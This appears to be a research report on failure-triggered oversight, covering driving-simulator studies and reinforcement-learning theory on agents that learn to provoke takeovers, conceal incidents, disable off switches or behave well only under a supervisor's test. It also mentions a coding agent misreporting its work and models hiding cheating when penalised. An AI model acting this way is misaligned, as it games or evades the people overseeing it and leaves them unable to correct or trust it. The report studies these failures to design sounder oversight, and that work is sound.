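# When failure-triggered oversight teaches AI systems to manufacture incidents

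## What is failure-triggered oversight, and how could it backfire?

Failure-triggered oversight means that people look at or act on an AI system only when a defined sign of failure appears, such as an alarm or a flagged transcript. This saves a lot of human time, but it can backfire while the system is still learning. If human help improves the results the system trains on, behaviour that brings help will also score well, and the system may learn to cause the failures that trigger it. The direct evidence for this comes mainly from simulated driving, where researchers have watched programs learn to make their supervisors take over. There is no direct evidence for agents built on language models, so the concern about them is based on inference.

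### A learner driver and its instructor

An instructor, either a person or a better program, can supervise a program that is learning to drive in a simulator. The instructor leaves the wheel alone while the car keeps to the middle of the road, and takes over and drives well when the car comes close to the edge. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up of this kind. The learner earned reward for progress towards its destination and 20 more on arrival. In one version, the instructor stepped in whenever the car got too close to another vehicle or the road boundary.

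That reward is the same for a stretch of road whether the learner or the instructor drives it. A clumsy learner makes little progress alone in the middle of the road, but a lot near the edge, where the instructor does the driving. So the learner can increase its reward, which is its only measure of success, by steering towards the edge, even though the instructor is there to prevent such steering.

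A few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, make this more exact. The definitions in OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, apply easily to the car. The policy is the rule that turns what the program observes into an action, here how far to steer and how hard to brake. The reward is the number the program receives after each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over the drive. Discounting shrinks a reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay, so arriving in a hundred steps is worth less than arriving in ten. The value of a situation is the expected return from that point on under a given policy, which the program has to estimate from past drives.

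An example with invented numbers shows how the value estimate can be misleading. Suppose the destination is 100 steps away, arriving earns a reward of 20, and each step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores the reward for progress. A certain arrival is then worth about 7.3 today. The learner arrives four times in ten when driving alone, so staying in the middle of the road is worth about 2.9. Steering to the edge adds ten steps, but the instructor then drives the rest of the way and always arrives, so steering to the edge is worth about 6.6. Any method that shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value will shift it towards the edge.

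The example makes the learner's task easier in one respect, because the instructor never gives the wheel back. In the main scheme that Peng and colleagues used, the instructor overrode only the actions it judged unacceptable, so a learner would have to keep choosing bad actions to have the instructor drive the whole trip.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the expert program with a human driver. They attributed the fault to the value estimate, which describes the learner and human together rather than the learner alone. A policy that follows the estimate can therefore look fine during training and fail as soon as the human leaves. Both teams added an intervention cost, a penalty in the agent's training objective for causing a takeover.

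### Triggers, incidents and schedules

The trigger is the rule or signal that calls for human attention. In the car, it could be a fixed distance from the edge or the instructor's judgement that things look bad. An incident is an event that is harmful or looks harmful, and that may set off the trigger. This definition is broader than the OECD's, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts. Under the OECD's definition, an incident has to lead to actual harm, for instance to people, property or critical infrastructure, and an event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The OECD would therefore class a car drifting towards a ditch as a hazard, but here it counts as an incident because the drift is enough to get the instructor's attention.

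Attention means any human time spent looking at the system, judging it or acting on it. The strongest form is a takeover, in which a human or an expert program replaces the agent's action with its own. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) illustrates milder forms with a recorded session of a coding agent. The agent failed to read a script because it used the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the right one. A supervisor who saw this could take control, check the agent's later claims more carefully, or let it carry on. More checking would have helped in this session, because the agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing when the code it had inspected contained it.

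A response affects incentives only if it is contingent, meaning more likely after one kind of behaviour than after another. For example, a driving instructor might grab the wheel whenever the learner nears the edge of the road. If the instructor instead took the wheel whenever a coin landed heads, the learner could not make this more or less likely by steering differently.

Later sections compare three schedules of oversight. Under triggered oversight, the agent gets attention after a sign of failure. A random audit is a check at a randomly chosen time, regardless of what the agent did. Continuous monitoring means recording or watching every step, whether or not anyone responds.

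That last qualification matters because real institutions often combine continuous monitoring with a trigger. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how regulators look for price-fixing in wholesale electricity markets and public procurement. Software screens bids and prices in bulk, and a deeper forensic review follows only if the pattern looks suspicious enough. The review therefore still depends on what the firms do, even though the monitoring is continuous. Similarly, filming the learner's whole drive doesn't change its incentives if the instructor still acts only at the edge.

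### Why people rely on triggers

Close supervision is exhausting. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, each participant supervised one car for about 50 minutes, or 30,000 training steps, and was in control for some 8,300 of those steps. Participants then rested for at least three hours. The researchers wanted fewer interventions partly because tired supervisors give wrong or late corrections, which spoil the training. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on the hazards of reinforcement learning, similarly points out that nobody wants to evaluate a deployed robot continually.

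Most of what a system does is also uneventful. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. A reviewer who sampled those calls evenly would spend nearly all their time on harmless look-ups. A trigger is meant to send the reviewer straight to the few steps that matter, and it often does so when the agent does not adapt to it.

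### AI agents on call

Companies that run software around the clock keep engineers "on call": when an alarm fires, it pages whoever is on duty, at dinner or at three in the morning. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that the whole practice exists to ration human attention, with alert thresholds set high because waking an engineer is expensive. Tane would have AI agents respond first and give them a tool for paging a human, to use only when they cannot work the problem out. (Tane is also building a company on this idea.)

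Versions of this are already in use. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that the on-call agent of Cognition, an AI coding company, handles thousands of real alerts a day. At one customer, it is the first responder to most engineering alerts, and it often repairs medium-severity faults or prepares and tests a code change before it pages anyone. At another, it handled half of all incidents from start to finish. The Kiro team gives its agent less autonomy. In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on duty read it and decided what to do.

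One reason to call a human is that AI agents can misidentify the cause of a failure. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but weak at telling causes from correlations. Models have improved quickly since then, and by October Cognition's agent had solved every fault in a public benchmark of live-system failures. But Rachleff and colleagues write that agents in production systems still stop at the first plausible cause, so the team runs a second agent alongside the first to challenge its reasoning.

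On-call engineers step in only after something has gone wrong. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that an agent will one day meet a fault it cannot handle, try to repair it, make it worse, and only then bring in a human. That would be a mistake with no incentive behind it. But the agent could learn this behaviour if developers trained it on whether each incident ended well and counted the engineers' rescue as part of the ending. A fault serious enough to bring in a good engineer could then score better than a small one that the agent had to fix by itself.

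The Kiro system does not fit that description because it uses no fine-tuned model, so a page to an engineer does not adjust the model's weights. But the system does feed the engineers' corrections, stored as text, into every later session. This is a much less direct channel than a reward, and it may not teach the same lesson.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting is slower, and harm itself triggers it. In aviation and other safety-critical fields, investigators collect data on accidents and near-misses and trace the chain of causes behind each one. Ezell and colleagues want the same for AI agents, and recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give these to investigators on request. Existing public databases depend on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

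Such a scheme records the agent continuously, but people read most of the record only after something has gone wrong. Their report may lead a developer to change a system prompt, a tool or the next round of training, but any incentive that reached the agent by such a long route would probably be weak. An on-call agent or a learner driver gets help within the same episode, which makes it much easier to learn to seek help.

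### No intention required

A learner can come to cause takeovers without any concept of an instructor, let alone a plan to exploit one. Early in training it steers the car more or less at random, and sometimes it ends up near the edge. The instructor takes over, the car makes good progress, and the reward goes into the record next to the action that came before it. The value estimate for that action rises, so the policy picks it more often, which produces more takeovers and more such records. Researchers in this area tend to describe this behavior with words that are handy but imply a motive the mechanism doesn't require. Peng and colleagues write of an agent that "deceives" the instructor, and Li and colleagues of one that learns to "abuse" human help.

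Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give an example in which the same process runs the other way. A warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, the opposite of what its owners wanted. The human was only protecting the robot, but the training process does not distinguish the human's habits from the weather, so the interventions become part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong recognized that the bias could go in either direction, and set out to design agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

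*Social Impact* gives a similar, better-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and might make messes to clean. Unlike the robot, the learner driver benefits from repair work that someone else does, so its failures use up the scarce human time that the trigger was meant to save.

### What a manufactured incident is not

A manufactured incident is one that an agent causes because of the response it brings, in the sense that the agent learned the behaviour in training because the response followed it and improved the return. The agent need not represent the response as a goal. A learner that runs off the road because it steers badly has had an ordinary accident, even if the instructor then comes to the rescue.

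A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires although nothing has gone wrong. For example, the distance sensor registers a painted line as the edge of the road, and the instructor grabs the wheel of a car that was safe. The trigger is at fault, and better calibration will usually fix it. But a false alarm can also be a manufactured incident, if the learner has come to steer for painted lines because doing so gets the instructor to take the wheel.

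An agent can also ask for help too often. A learner with a button that calls the instructor may press it at every bend, and an on-call agent may page an engineer for every alert. This wastes time, but the request is open and nobody has to get near a ditch. Designers should be careful about how they reduce these requests. If pressing the button lowers the learner's reward and drifting to the edge of the road does not, the learner could start drifting to get help, which is more dangerous than asking too often.

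Concealment is behaviour that keeps a real incident from firing the trigger. For example, the learner might clip a kerb at an angle the sensor does not cover. We should expect concealment when the response lowers the agent's return, as the shutdowns did in the warehouse, and there is some evidence of it in language models. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and others, which found that penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task could lead them to hide the bad behaviour. An intervention cost carries a similar risk because it gives the learner a reason to avoid interventions, which it can do either by driving better or by keeping incidents out of the sensor's range. The number of alarms is therefore a poor guide to how safe the car is, since manufactured incidents raise it, concealment lowers it, and the driving may be getting worse in both cases.

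## When does causing an incident pay, and when would an agent learn it?

An agent that gets attention through a failure usually loses something, such as time or points deducted for the failure itself. Whether this is worthwhile for the agent depends on how that loss compares with the extra attention the failure brings. The model below makes this comparison exact. It is this report's own illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out a lot, including overseers who adapt.

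### A small model

Suppose an agent can either carry on with normal work or cause an incident. Five quantities decide which choice gives the higher return:

- qN is the probability that the trigger fires during normal work.
- qI is the probability that the trigger fires after a caused incident.
- A is what attention adds to the agent's return.
- p is the penalty the agent pays whenever the trigger fires.
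- c is what the incident itself costs the agent.

Carrying on is worth qN(A − p) on average, because the trigger fires with probability qN and attention then brings A less the penalty. Causing the incident is worth qI(A − p) − c. So causing it pays when

(qI − qN)(A − p) > c.

The first bracket is how much the incident raises the chance of attention, and the second is the value of attention minus the penalty. Suppose the trigger fires 2% of the time in normal work (qN = 0.02) and 90% of the time after a caused incident (qI = 0.9). Attention is worth 5, causing the incident loses the agent 1, and there is no penalty. The left side is then 0.88 × 5 = 4.4, so the agent has a net gain of 3.4.

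The condition does not include harm to anyone else. The term c measures only the loss in the agent's own return, so a dent in somebody else's car adds nothing to c if the reward ignores it.

A more accurate trigger makes the problem worse, because the agent gains more from causing the incidents it detects. If the trigger caught only one incident in five (qI = 0.2), the left side would be 0.18 × 5 = 0.9, and causing an incident would not be worthwhile. But nobody would choose a trigger that misses four out of five real incidents.

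### Adding random audits

Under a purely random audit, qI and qN are equal, so the left side is zero however much the agent gains from attention. Causing an incident then only lowers the agent's payoff by 1.

Few overseers would give up the trigger, so a more realistic arrangement keeps it and adds random audits at rate r. Attention then arrives with probability r + (1 − r)qN in normal work and r + (1 − r)qI after an incident. The difference is (1 − r)(qI − qN), so the audits multiply the original gain by 1 − r. Auditing one occasion in ten lowers the gain from 4.4 to 3.96, and auditing half lowers it to 2.2. The gain falls below the cost of 1 only once r passes about 0.77. At that rate, people are checking more than three occasions in four, and the trigger saves them very little work.

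Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that an audit helps the agent as much as the triggered response does. If the auditor only reads the log, the agent still needs the alarm to bring someone who fixes the problem, so the gain stays at 4.4 at any audit rate.

### How large should a penalty be?

A penalty works on the other bracket. With the same numbers, causing an incident stops paying once 0.88 × (5 − p) falls below 1, which happens at a penalty of about 3.86. Above 5, a different problem starts. Attention now costs the agent more than it brings, so when a real incident happens, the agent does better if the trigger stays silent. If hiding an incident is free, only penalties between about 3.86 and 5 deter manufacture without making concealment pay. (If hiding takes some effort, the upper limit is a bit higher.)

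The width of that range is c / (qI − qN), about 1.14 here, so it shrinks as c, the cost of causing an incident, falls. If c is 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs from about 4.89 to 5, and the designer has to match the value of attention almost exactly.

That value also changes during a task. After a setback, the agent's prospects on its own are worse, so help is worth more. If A rises from 5 to 7, a penalty of 4.5 no longer deters the agent from causing an incident, because the expected gain of 0.88 × 2.5 = 2.2 is more than it loses from the incident itself. On an easy stretch, A might fall to 3, and the same penalty would then make concealment worthwhile. A fixed penalty can therefore encourage both manufactured incidents and concealment in a single drive.

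Orseau and Armstrong mention Armstrong's earlier idea of a compensatory reward, which would avoid this by removing the bias an interruption introduces. In the terms used here, the reward resets p to equal A every time. Attention then leaves the return unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by seeking or avoiding it. But somebody has to work out A again at each interruption, probably from unreliable value estimates.

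### Where the value of attention comes from

Attention adds to the return only if the training set-up lets it. This can happen in at least four ways:

- A takeover can raise the score credited to the agent. The learner drivers in the previous section earned reward for progress no matter who was at the wheel.
- Help can finish the task. In the earlier example of the 100-step drive, the instructor's help was worth about 4.4, while the detour to the edge cost only about 0.7.
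- A reset can end a bad episode. A robot wedged in a corner might lose half a point per step with ten steps left to run. Somebody who ends the episode early saves it 5 points.
- Feedback can itself carry reward. If people rate only the work that the trigger sends them, and their ratings are the agent's only source of points, then unflagged work earns nothing, however good it is.

These are mostly choices about how to count reward, and fixing one problem can easily create another. A programmer could stop counting reward when the instructor takes over, so that the agent gets no credit for the instructor's driving. But if the rest of the drive was going to score below zero, ending the count early still raises the agent's total.

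### How a learner finds out

An agent does not need to be given any of these quantities. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the program keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next situation. The learning rate sets how far the estimate moves.

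In a simple example, a drive has three steps: leaving the middle of the road, drifting, and reaching the edge, where the instructor's response adds 5 to the return. The estimates for all three steps start at zero, the learning rate is a half, and each step of delay reduces the value by 1%. The first drive changes only the estimate for the last step, which rises to 2.5. On the second drive, the estimate for drifting rises to half of the discounted 2.5, or about 1.24. On the third, the estimate for leaving the middle rises to about 0.61. After many drives, the three estimates settle near 4.90, 4.95 and 5.

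The value of the instructor's response has now spread back to an action taken well before it, while the car is still safe. The action has instrumental value, meaning it scores well only because of what it leads to. If the instructor stops helping and training continues, the rewards at the edge get worse, that drop spreads back through the estimates in the same way, and the policy gradually stops steering towards the edge. A policy that no longer updates would keep steering towards the edge whether or not anyone was there to help.

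Attention would have final value if the agent's objective rewarded it for its own sake. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends a proposal of roughly this kind, giving an AI the ultimate goal of shutting itself down. An agent that could reach its off-button would press it, and one that learned to escape human control would shut down instead of doing harm. The main objection, which Goldstein credits to Soares and others, is that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Causing a sufficiently alarming incident would be one way to do that. Goldstein thinks the problem is not so serious. But removing the practical benefits of a response would not help with such an agent, because it would want the response anyway.

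### Interruptions that leave no trace

Some learning algorithms can take account of interventions and others cannot, so the same incentive may produce different behaviour. In their work on interruptible agents, Orseau and Armstrong modelled an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so the learning algorithm processes the forced actions as if the agent had chosen them. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own choices still approach those that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

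They give a two-state example of how an agent can fail this test. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it earns 1 per step, except when an interruption forces an action that earns nothing and sends it back. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that maximises its actual return stays in the first state. If the forced action were better than the agent's own, the agent could seek interruptions for the same reason.

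Q-learning is safely interruptible, but the closely related algorithm Sarsa is not. Sarsa updates using the estimate for the action that actually comes next, rather than the best next action as Q-learning does, so a forced bad action lowers the estimate for the step before it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this in a variant called Safe Sarsa, whose update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

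Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee of safe interruptibility requires the agent to keep exploring. If a human always interrupts in a certain situation, the agent may never learn what its own actions would have led to there. They therefore make interruptions random and let their probability approach certainty only slowly. They also proved a weaker version of the guarantee for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, so being a powerful learner does not by itself prevent an agent from being safely interruptible. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

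### Four algorithms with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, answered part of that question. They extended the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which specifies the possible situations, the actions, and the result and reward of each action. Their modified-action version adds a rule for which action the agent actually carries out, given the situation and the agent's whole policy. The rule can describe an instructor grabbing the wheel, a supervisor who first tests the policy in a simulator, or a robot with a broken motor.

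An agent that loses reward to such a rule can respond in two ways. It can seek situations where the rule interferes less, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change what it does in its current situation so that the rule does not apply, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Steering to the edge of the road to get help is the reverse of an adversarial state incentive, because the agent seeks a situation where the rule works in its favour.

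Langlois and Everitt proved that the four algorithms they studied treat the rule differently:

- Q-learning ignores it. Where the algorithm converges, it learns the policy that would be best if every chosen action went ahead unchanged, so it has neither incentive.
- Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, ignores the rule too.
- Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary kind, takes account of future modifications but not of the one that applies to its current action. It therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive. It also may not converge at all.
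- Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy and keep what scores well. They look only at the total reward, so they respond to the rule in any way that pays and have both incentives.

Earlier work suggested that an algorithm's response to modifications depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores modifications.

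In the first of three experiments, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In the simulation, completing the task earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1. For real, the same actions earned 2 and 3. Whenever the agent went for the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, at a cost to the agent of 3. (A random switch sent the agent to the other task a tenth of the time, so that it experienced both.)

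Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each one reached the same policy in every run. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it and got caught. Empirical Sarsa exploited the simulated task, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy earned the most. It fooled the supervisor by doing the simulated task honestly, then exploited the flaw in the real one. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms that got caught are preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

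The other two experiments used small grids. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random and it struggled to reach its goal.

| Algorithm | Real or simulated task | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to exploit the real task, gets caught | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
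| Virtual Sarsa | Tries to exploit the real task, gets caught | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Exploits the simulated task | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves in simulation, exploits the real task | Disables it | Avoids |

The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests, because individual runs switched between strategies late in training. It is still clear overall that an algorithm that ignores the supervisor also ignores the whisky. This indifference to interventions is useful with an overseer but becomes harmful if the agent ought to avoid the damage they cause.

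### Takeovers and rescues

In all three experiments, the modification lowers the agent's score, but an agent has reason to manufacture an incident only if the modification raises it. The proofs cover both cases because they hold for any rule that changes actions. So, in theory, a Q-learning driver should not learn to provoke takeovers. When the instructor brakes at the edge, the update credits braking there, which the learner could have done itself, so the learner gets better at driving rather than at getting help.

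There are several ways to lose this protection, and the simplest is to record the wrong action. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the training data contained the drunk agent's intended moves instead of its actual ones, the effect of the whisky would become part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, if the data pair the learner's bad steering with the good outcome of the instructor's driving, Q-learning will learn that bad steering at the edge works well.

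The convergence proof also requires the agent to carry out every action in every situation again and again. An instructor who always takes over at the edge prevents this, so the estimates for the learner's own actions there may never be corrected. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each situation, whereas a learner driver usually uses a neural network that extrapolates to situations it has rarely seen. The driving experiments in the next section show what can happen when these conditions don't hold.

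A learner can gain only so much from an instructor's takeover, because the instructor takes actions the learner could have taken itself. A learner that already drove perfectly would gain nothing. The incentive to cause a takeover is therefore largest while the learner performs badly, although a learner that hands over every difficult stretch may stay bad at it. Many human responses have no such limit. An on-call engineer might replace a broken disk or use a password the agent lacks. This kind of help changes the environment rather than the agent's action, so the results on ignoring modified actions do not apply. A Q-learning agent would learn to value the engineer's arrival as it would any other useful consequence of the incident.

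Langlois and Everitt did not test policy-gradient methods, which developers mostly use for reinforcement learning on language models. These methods adjust a policy according to the rewards that follow its choices. If those rewards include the effect of human help, training would probably respond to that effect much as an evolution strategy does, but this is an inference from the kind of objective involved.

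### Rewards that appear only under a monitor

So far we have assumed that every reward reaches the agent's training, but often a reward does so only if a person or sensor is there to observe the agent. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from smart sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no negative feedback, even though the spill is just as undesirable.

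In this model, the environment produces a reward for every action, and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or only a blank. The monitor has its own states and can impose its own penalties. The agent's goal is to maximise the full reward, including the part it cannot see. So if the agent breaks a sensor, it no longer sees the penalty for a spill, but the penalty still counts towards its total reward.

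What the agent learns then depends heavily on how its algorithm handles rewards it doesn't observe. Parisi and colleagues tried treating a missing reward as zero. In a three-by-three grid where the agent could request monitoring on any step for a penalty of 0.2, it did so only when it was about to reach the goal and collect a reward. It crossed squares that carried a 10-point penalty without monitoring, because it counted the unseen penalties as zero.

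*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) repeated the comparison with neural networks and a larger task. A robot had to water eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It also lost 0.2 for each step on which it asked for monitoring. The best policy is to ask for monitoring while learning and then stop asking.

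Over ten runs, an agent that counted missing rewards as zero never stopped asking. A second agent discarded every step with a missing reward and learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. A third trained a model on the rewards it had seen to predict the missing ones. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

The first agent shows how feedback can become valuable purely because of how rewards are counted. Watering a dry plant counts as 0.8 with the monitor on (1 less the fee) and as 0 with it off, although the plant gets the same water. These agents asked openly, so they manufactured no incidents. But if the only way to switch the monitor on had been to knock over a pot, and rewards were counted the same way, the agent would have gained by knocking over pots whenever doing so lost it less reward than it made visible.

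An agent can also have a good reason to seek monitoring, because it cannot learn a task whose rewards it never sees. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent sees what coins are worth only after pushing a button, and it loses points at every step until it collects a coin. A common way to encourage exploration is to have the agent assume that anything untested is very good, but this fails here. The small and large coins look equally promising, so the agent takes the small one, which is closer and ends the losses sooner. To learn which coin is better, it has to lose points on the way to the button first. If the "button" in a real system is an alarm, an agent designed to explore well could set it off just to get information.

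Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, for instance because no supervisor ever works in the evening. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an optimistic agent would then keep looking for feedback forever. Their algorithm searches thoroughly for rewards it might be able to see, then assumes the worst about any that remain hidden. It therefore chooses a known pile of gold over an unknown that could be a snake or a treasure chest.

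That caution gives up some reward, but guessing also has risks. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the robot got feedback only in the left half of the room. It correctly kept watering plants in the right half, but it also watered the cacti there about as often, losing a point each time, because it had never seen a cactus under the monitor. When they trained 500 reward models and chose policies that did well under the more pessimistic ones, the robot watered unfamiliar plants up to five times less often. Failure-triggered oversight leaves a similar gap in feedback, since ordinary work gets none until something about it looks wrong.

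## Have trained agents learned to provoke takeovers?

Trained agents have probably learned to provoke takeovers, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks. In three driving studies, learners that were not penalized for takeovers drove straight toward the edge of the road when tested alone. The researchers concluded that these learners had been causing takeovers to benefit from someone else's driving. But a car can also leave the road because it never learned to steer, and none of the three teams reports a test that would distinguish between the two explanations. A robotics study from November 2026 makes it more plausible that agents learn to provoke takeovers.

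### An expert program as instructor

Peng and colleagues call their method Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO). They ran it in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The instructor, or "expert", was a driving program that they had already trained at length, with extra penalties for dangerous actions. On test roads it reached its destination 86% of the time. Each step of a training drive goes as follows:

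1. The learner proposes an action, such as steering slightly left.
2. A switch checks how likely the expert would be to choose that action. If the likelihood reaches a threshold, the car carries the action out. If not, the expert's own choice replaces it, and the step counts as a takeover.
3. The program records the situation, the action the car carried out, the reward (the same whoever is driving) and the next situation.
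4. The program updates its value estimates and its policy from these records. For situations in which the expert took over, an extra term raises the estimate for the expert's action and lowers the estimate for the learner's.

The trigger here is an action the expert finds unlikely, so a learner could set it off wherever the car is, even in the middle of an empty lane, by yanking the wheel. The learner would lose almost nothing by doing this, because the expert replaces the action before the car carries it out. In the model from the previous section, c is close to zero, so nearly any benefit from the expert's driving makes a takeover worth causing.

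To prevent this, Peng and colleagues capped takeovers at 20 steps per drive. They enforced the cap with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The learner maximises

return − λ × (takeover steps − 20),

where the multiplier λ works as a price per takeover step. If drives average 30 takeover steps, training raises the price, and if they average 15, it lowers it. A separate network predicts future takeovers, so an action that leads to one ten steps later also looks expensive.

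Adjusting the penalty in the simplest way made training unstable, because the penalty kept overshooting. The team therefore used a PID controller, a control-engineering method that also accounts for past errors and how fast the error is changing.

The learner practised on 100 roads for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The researchers then tested it without the expert on 50 other roads. Over five runs with different random seeds, it reached its destination 85% of the time, with an average return of 388.

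They also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed. Without the cap, takeovers during training became extremely frequent, and the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road. It never reached its destination in any of the five runs, and its return fell to 38. The other ablations did much less damage, with success rates of 0.80 without the extra term for the expert's actions, 0.67 without the PID controller, and 0.57 with the fixed-distance trigger mentioned earlier.

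### A human at the wheel

Li and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Peng's, call their method Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). A human supervisor watched the simulated road and could take over with a real steering wheel and pedals.

HACO has no driving reward and instead learns a "proxy" value function from the human's behaviour. Each takeover step provides two actions for the same situation, the one the learner proposed and the one the human chose. Training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the learner's. The usual updates then carry these values back to earlier situations, so a situation gets a high value if it tends to lead to others where the human's actions have high values. The learner also gets a bonus for varying its actions, which encourages it to explore, and a penalty for interventions.

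In this system, new value comes only from takeovers and the bonus for variety. Good driving that nobody interrupts adds none by itself, as in the earlier case where feedback carries reward.

With the complete method, the learner reached its destination in 83% of tests without the human. When the researchers removed the intervention cost, its success rate fell to zero and its return fell from 349 to 85. The car again drove towards the road boundary. Li and colleagues explain that it had learned to make the human take over all the time, which raised its proxy values but left it unable to drive alone.

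Li and colleagues also tried a simple intervention cost of 1 per takeover. This failed in a different way, with the car staying at its starting point in tests. They attribute this to the human's reaction time. Suppose the car drifts towards a cone and the human takes half a second to respond. By then the learner may already be steering away, so the penalty applies to the correction rather than the mistake. After enough of these misplaced penalties, the learner can't tell which actions were wrong.

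They made the cost depend on how much the two actions differ. Each action is treated as an arrow whose coordinates are steering and acceleration, and the cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows. Suppose the human steers left and brakes, and that steering and acceleration are equally strong in every action. The cost is then 0 for a learner that does the same, 1 for one that steers left but accelerates, and 2 for one that steers right and accelerates. A learner that was already correcting its mistake therefore incurs little cost, even if the human takes over late.

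The cosine compares only the direction of the arrows, not their length, so a learner that touches the brake when the human slams it receives no penalty. The penalty also applies only to the first step of a takeover, so a long takeover is penalized no more than a short one. That may be why the human's habits mattered so much. When the human took over less often but drove for longer each time, the success rate was only 0.40.

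The parked car may have another explanation as well. Without a driving reward, a car that stands still gives up very little, while every movement risks a penalty. (A human watching a parked car would presumably take over at some point, so this can't be the whole story.)

Li and colleagues ran the complete method three times, but each of these ablations only once, with one human subject. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, and a human supervisor adds more variation, so the fall to zero would be weak evidence on its own. Peng and colleagues saw the same behaviour in all five of their runs, which gives it some support.

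### Does HAIM-DRL replicate the result?

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) builds on HACO's method. It keeps HACO's proxy values and cosine cost, and adds a cost for disturbing the traffic behind, for example by braking sharply. One experienced driver supervised the training. The complete method reached a success rate of 0.85, and removing the intervention cost reduced this to 0.02.

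| Method | Version | Return | Success when tested alone | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Complete | 388 | 0.85 | 5 |
| EGPO | No cap on takeovers | 38 | 0.00 | 5 |
| EGPO | No driving reward | 380 | 0.79 | 5 |
| HACO | Complete | 349 | 0.83 | 3 |
| HACO | No intervention cost | 85 | 0.00 | 1 |
| HACO | Flat penalty of 1 | 23 | 0.00 | 1 |
| HAIM-DRL | Complete | 354 | 0.85 | 3 |
| HAIM-DRL | No intervention cost | 82 | 0.02 | 1 |
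| HAIM-DRL | Flat penalty of 1 | 25 | 0.02 | 1 |

HAIM-DRL's apparent replication of HACO matches the original surprisingly closely. When the human took over less often, the success rate was 0.397 in both papers, and the returns were 219 and 220. Single runs with a human in the loop would normally differ by more. HAIM-DRL also shares its simulator and most of its equations with HACO, so it adds little independent evidence.

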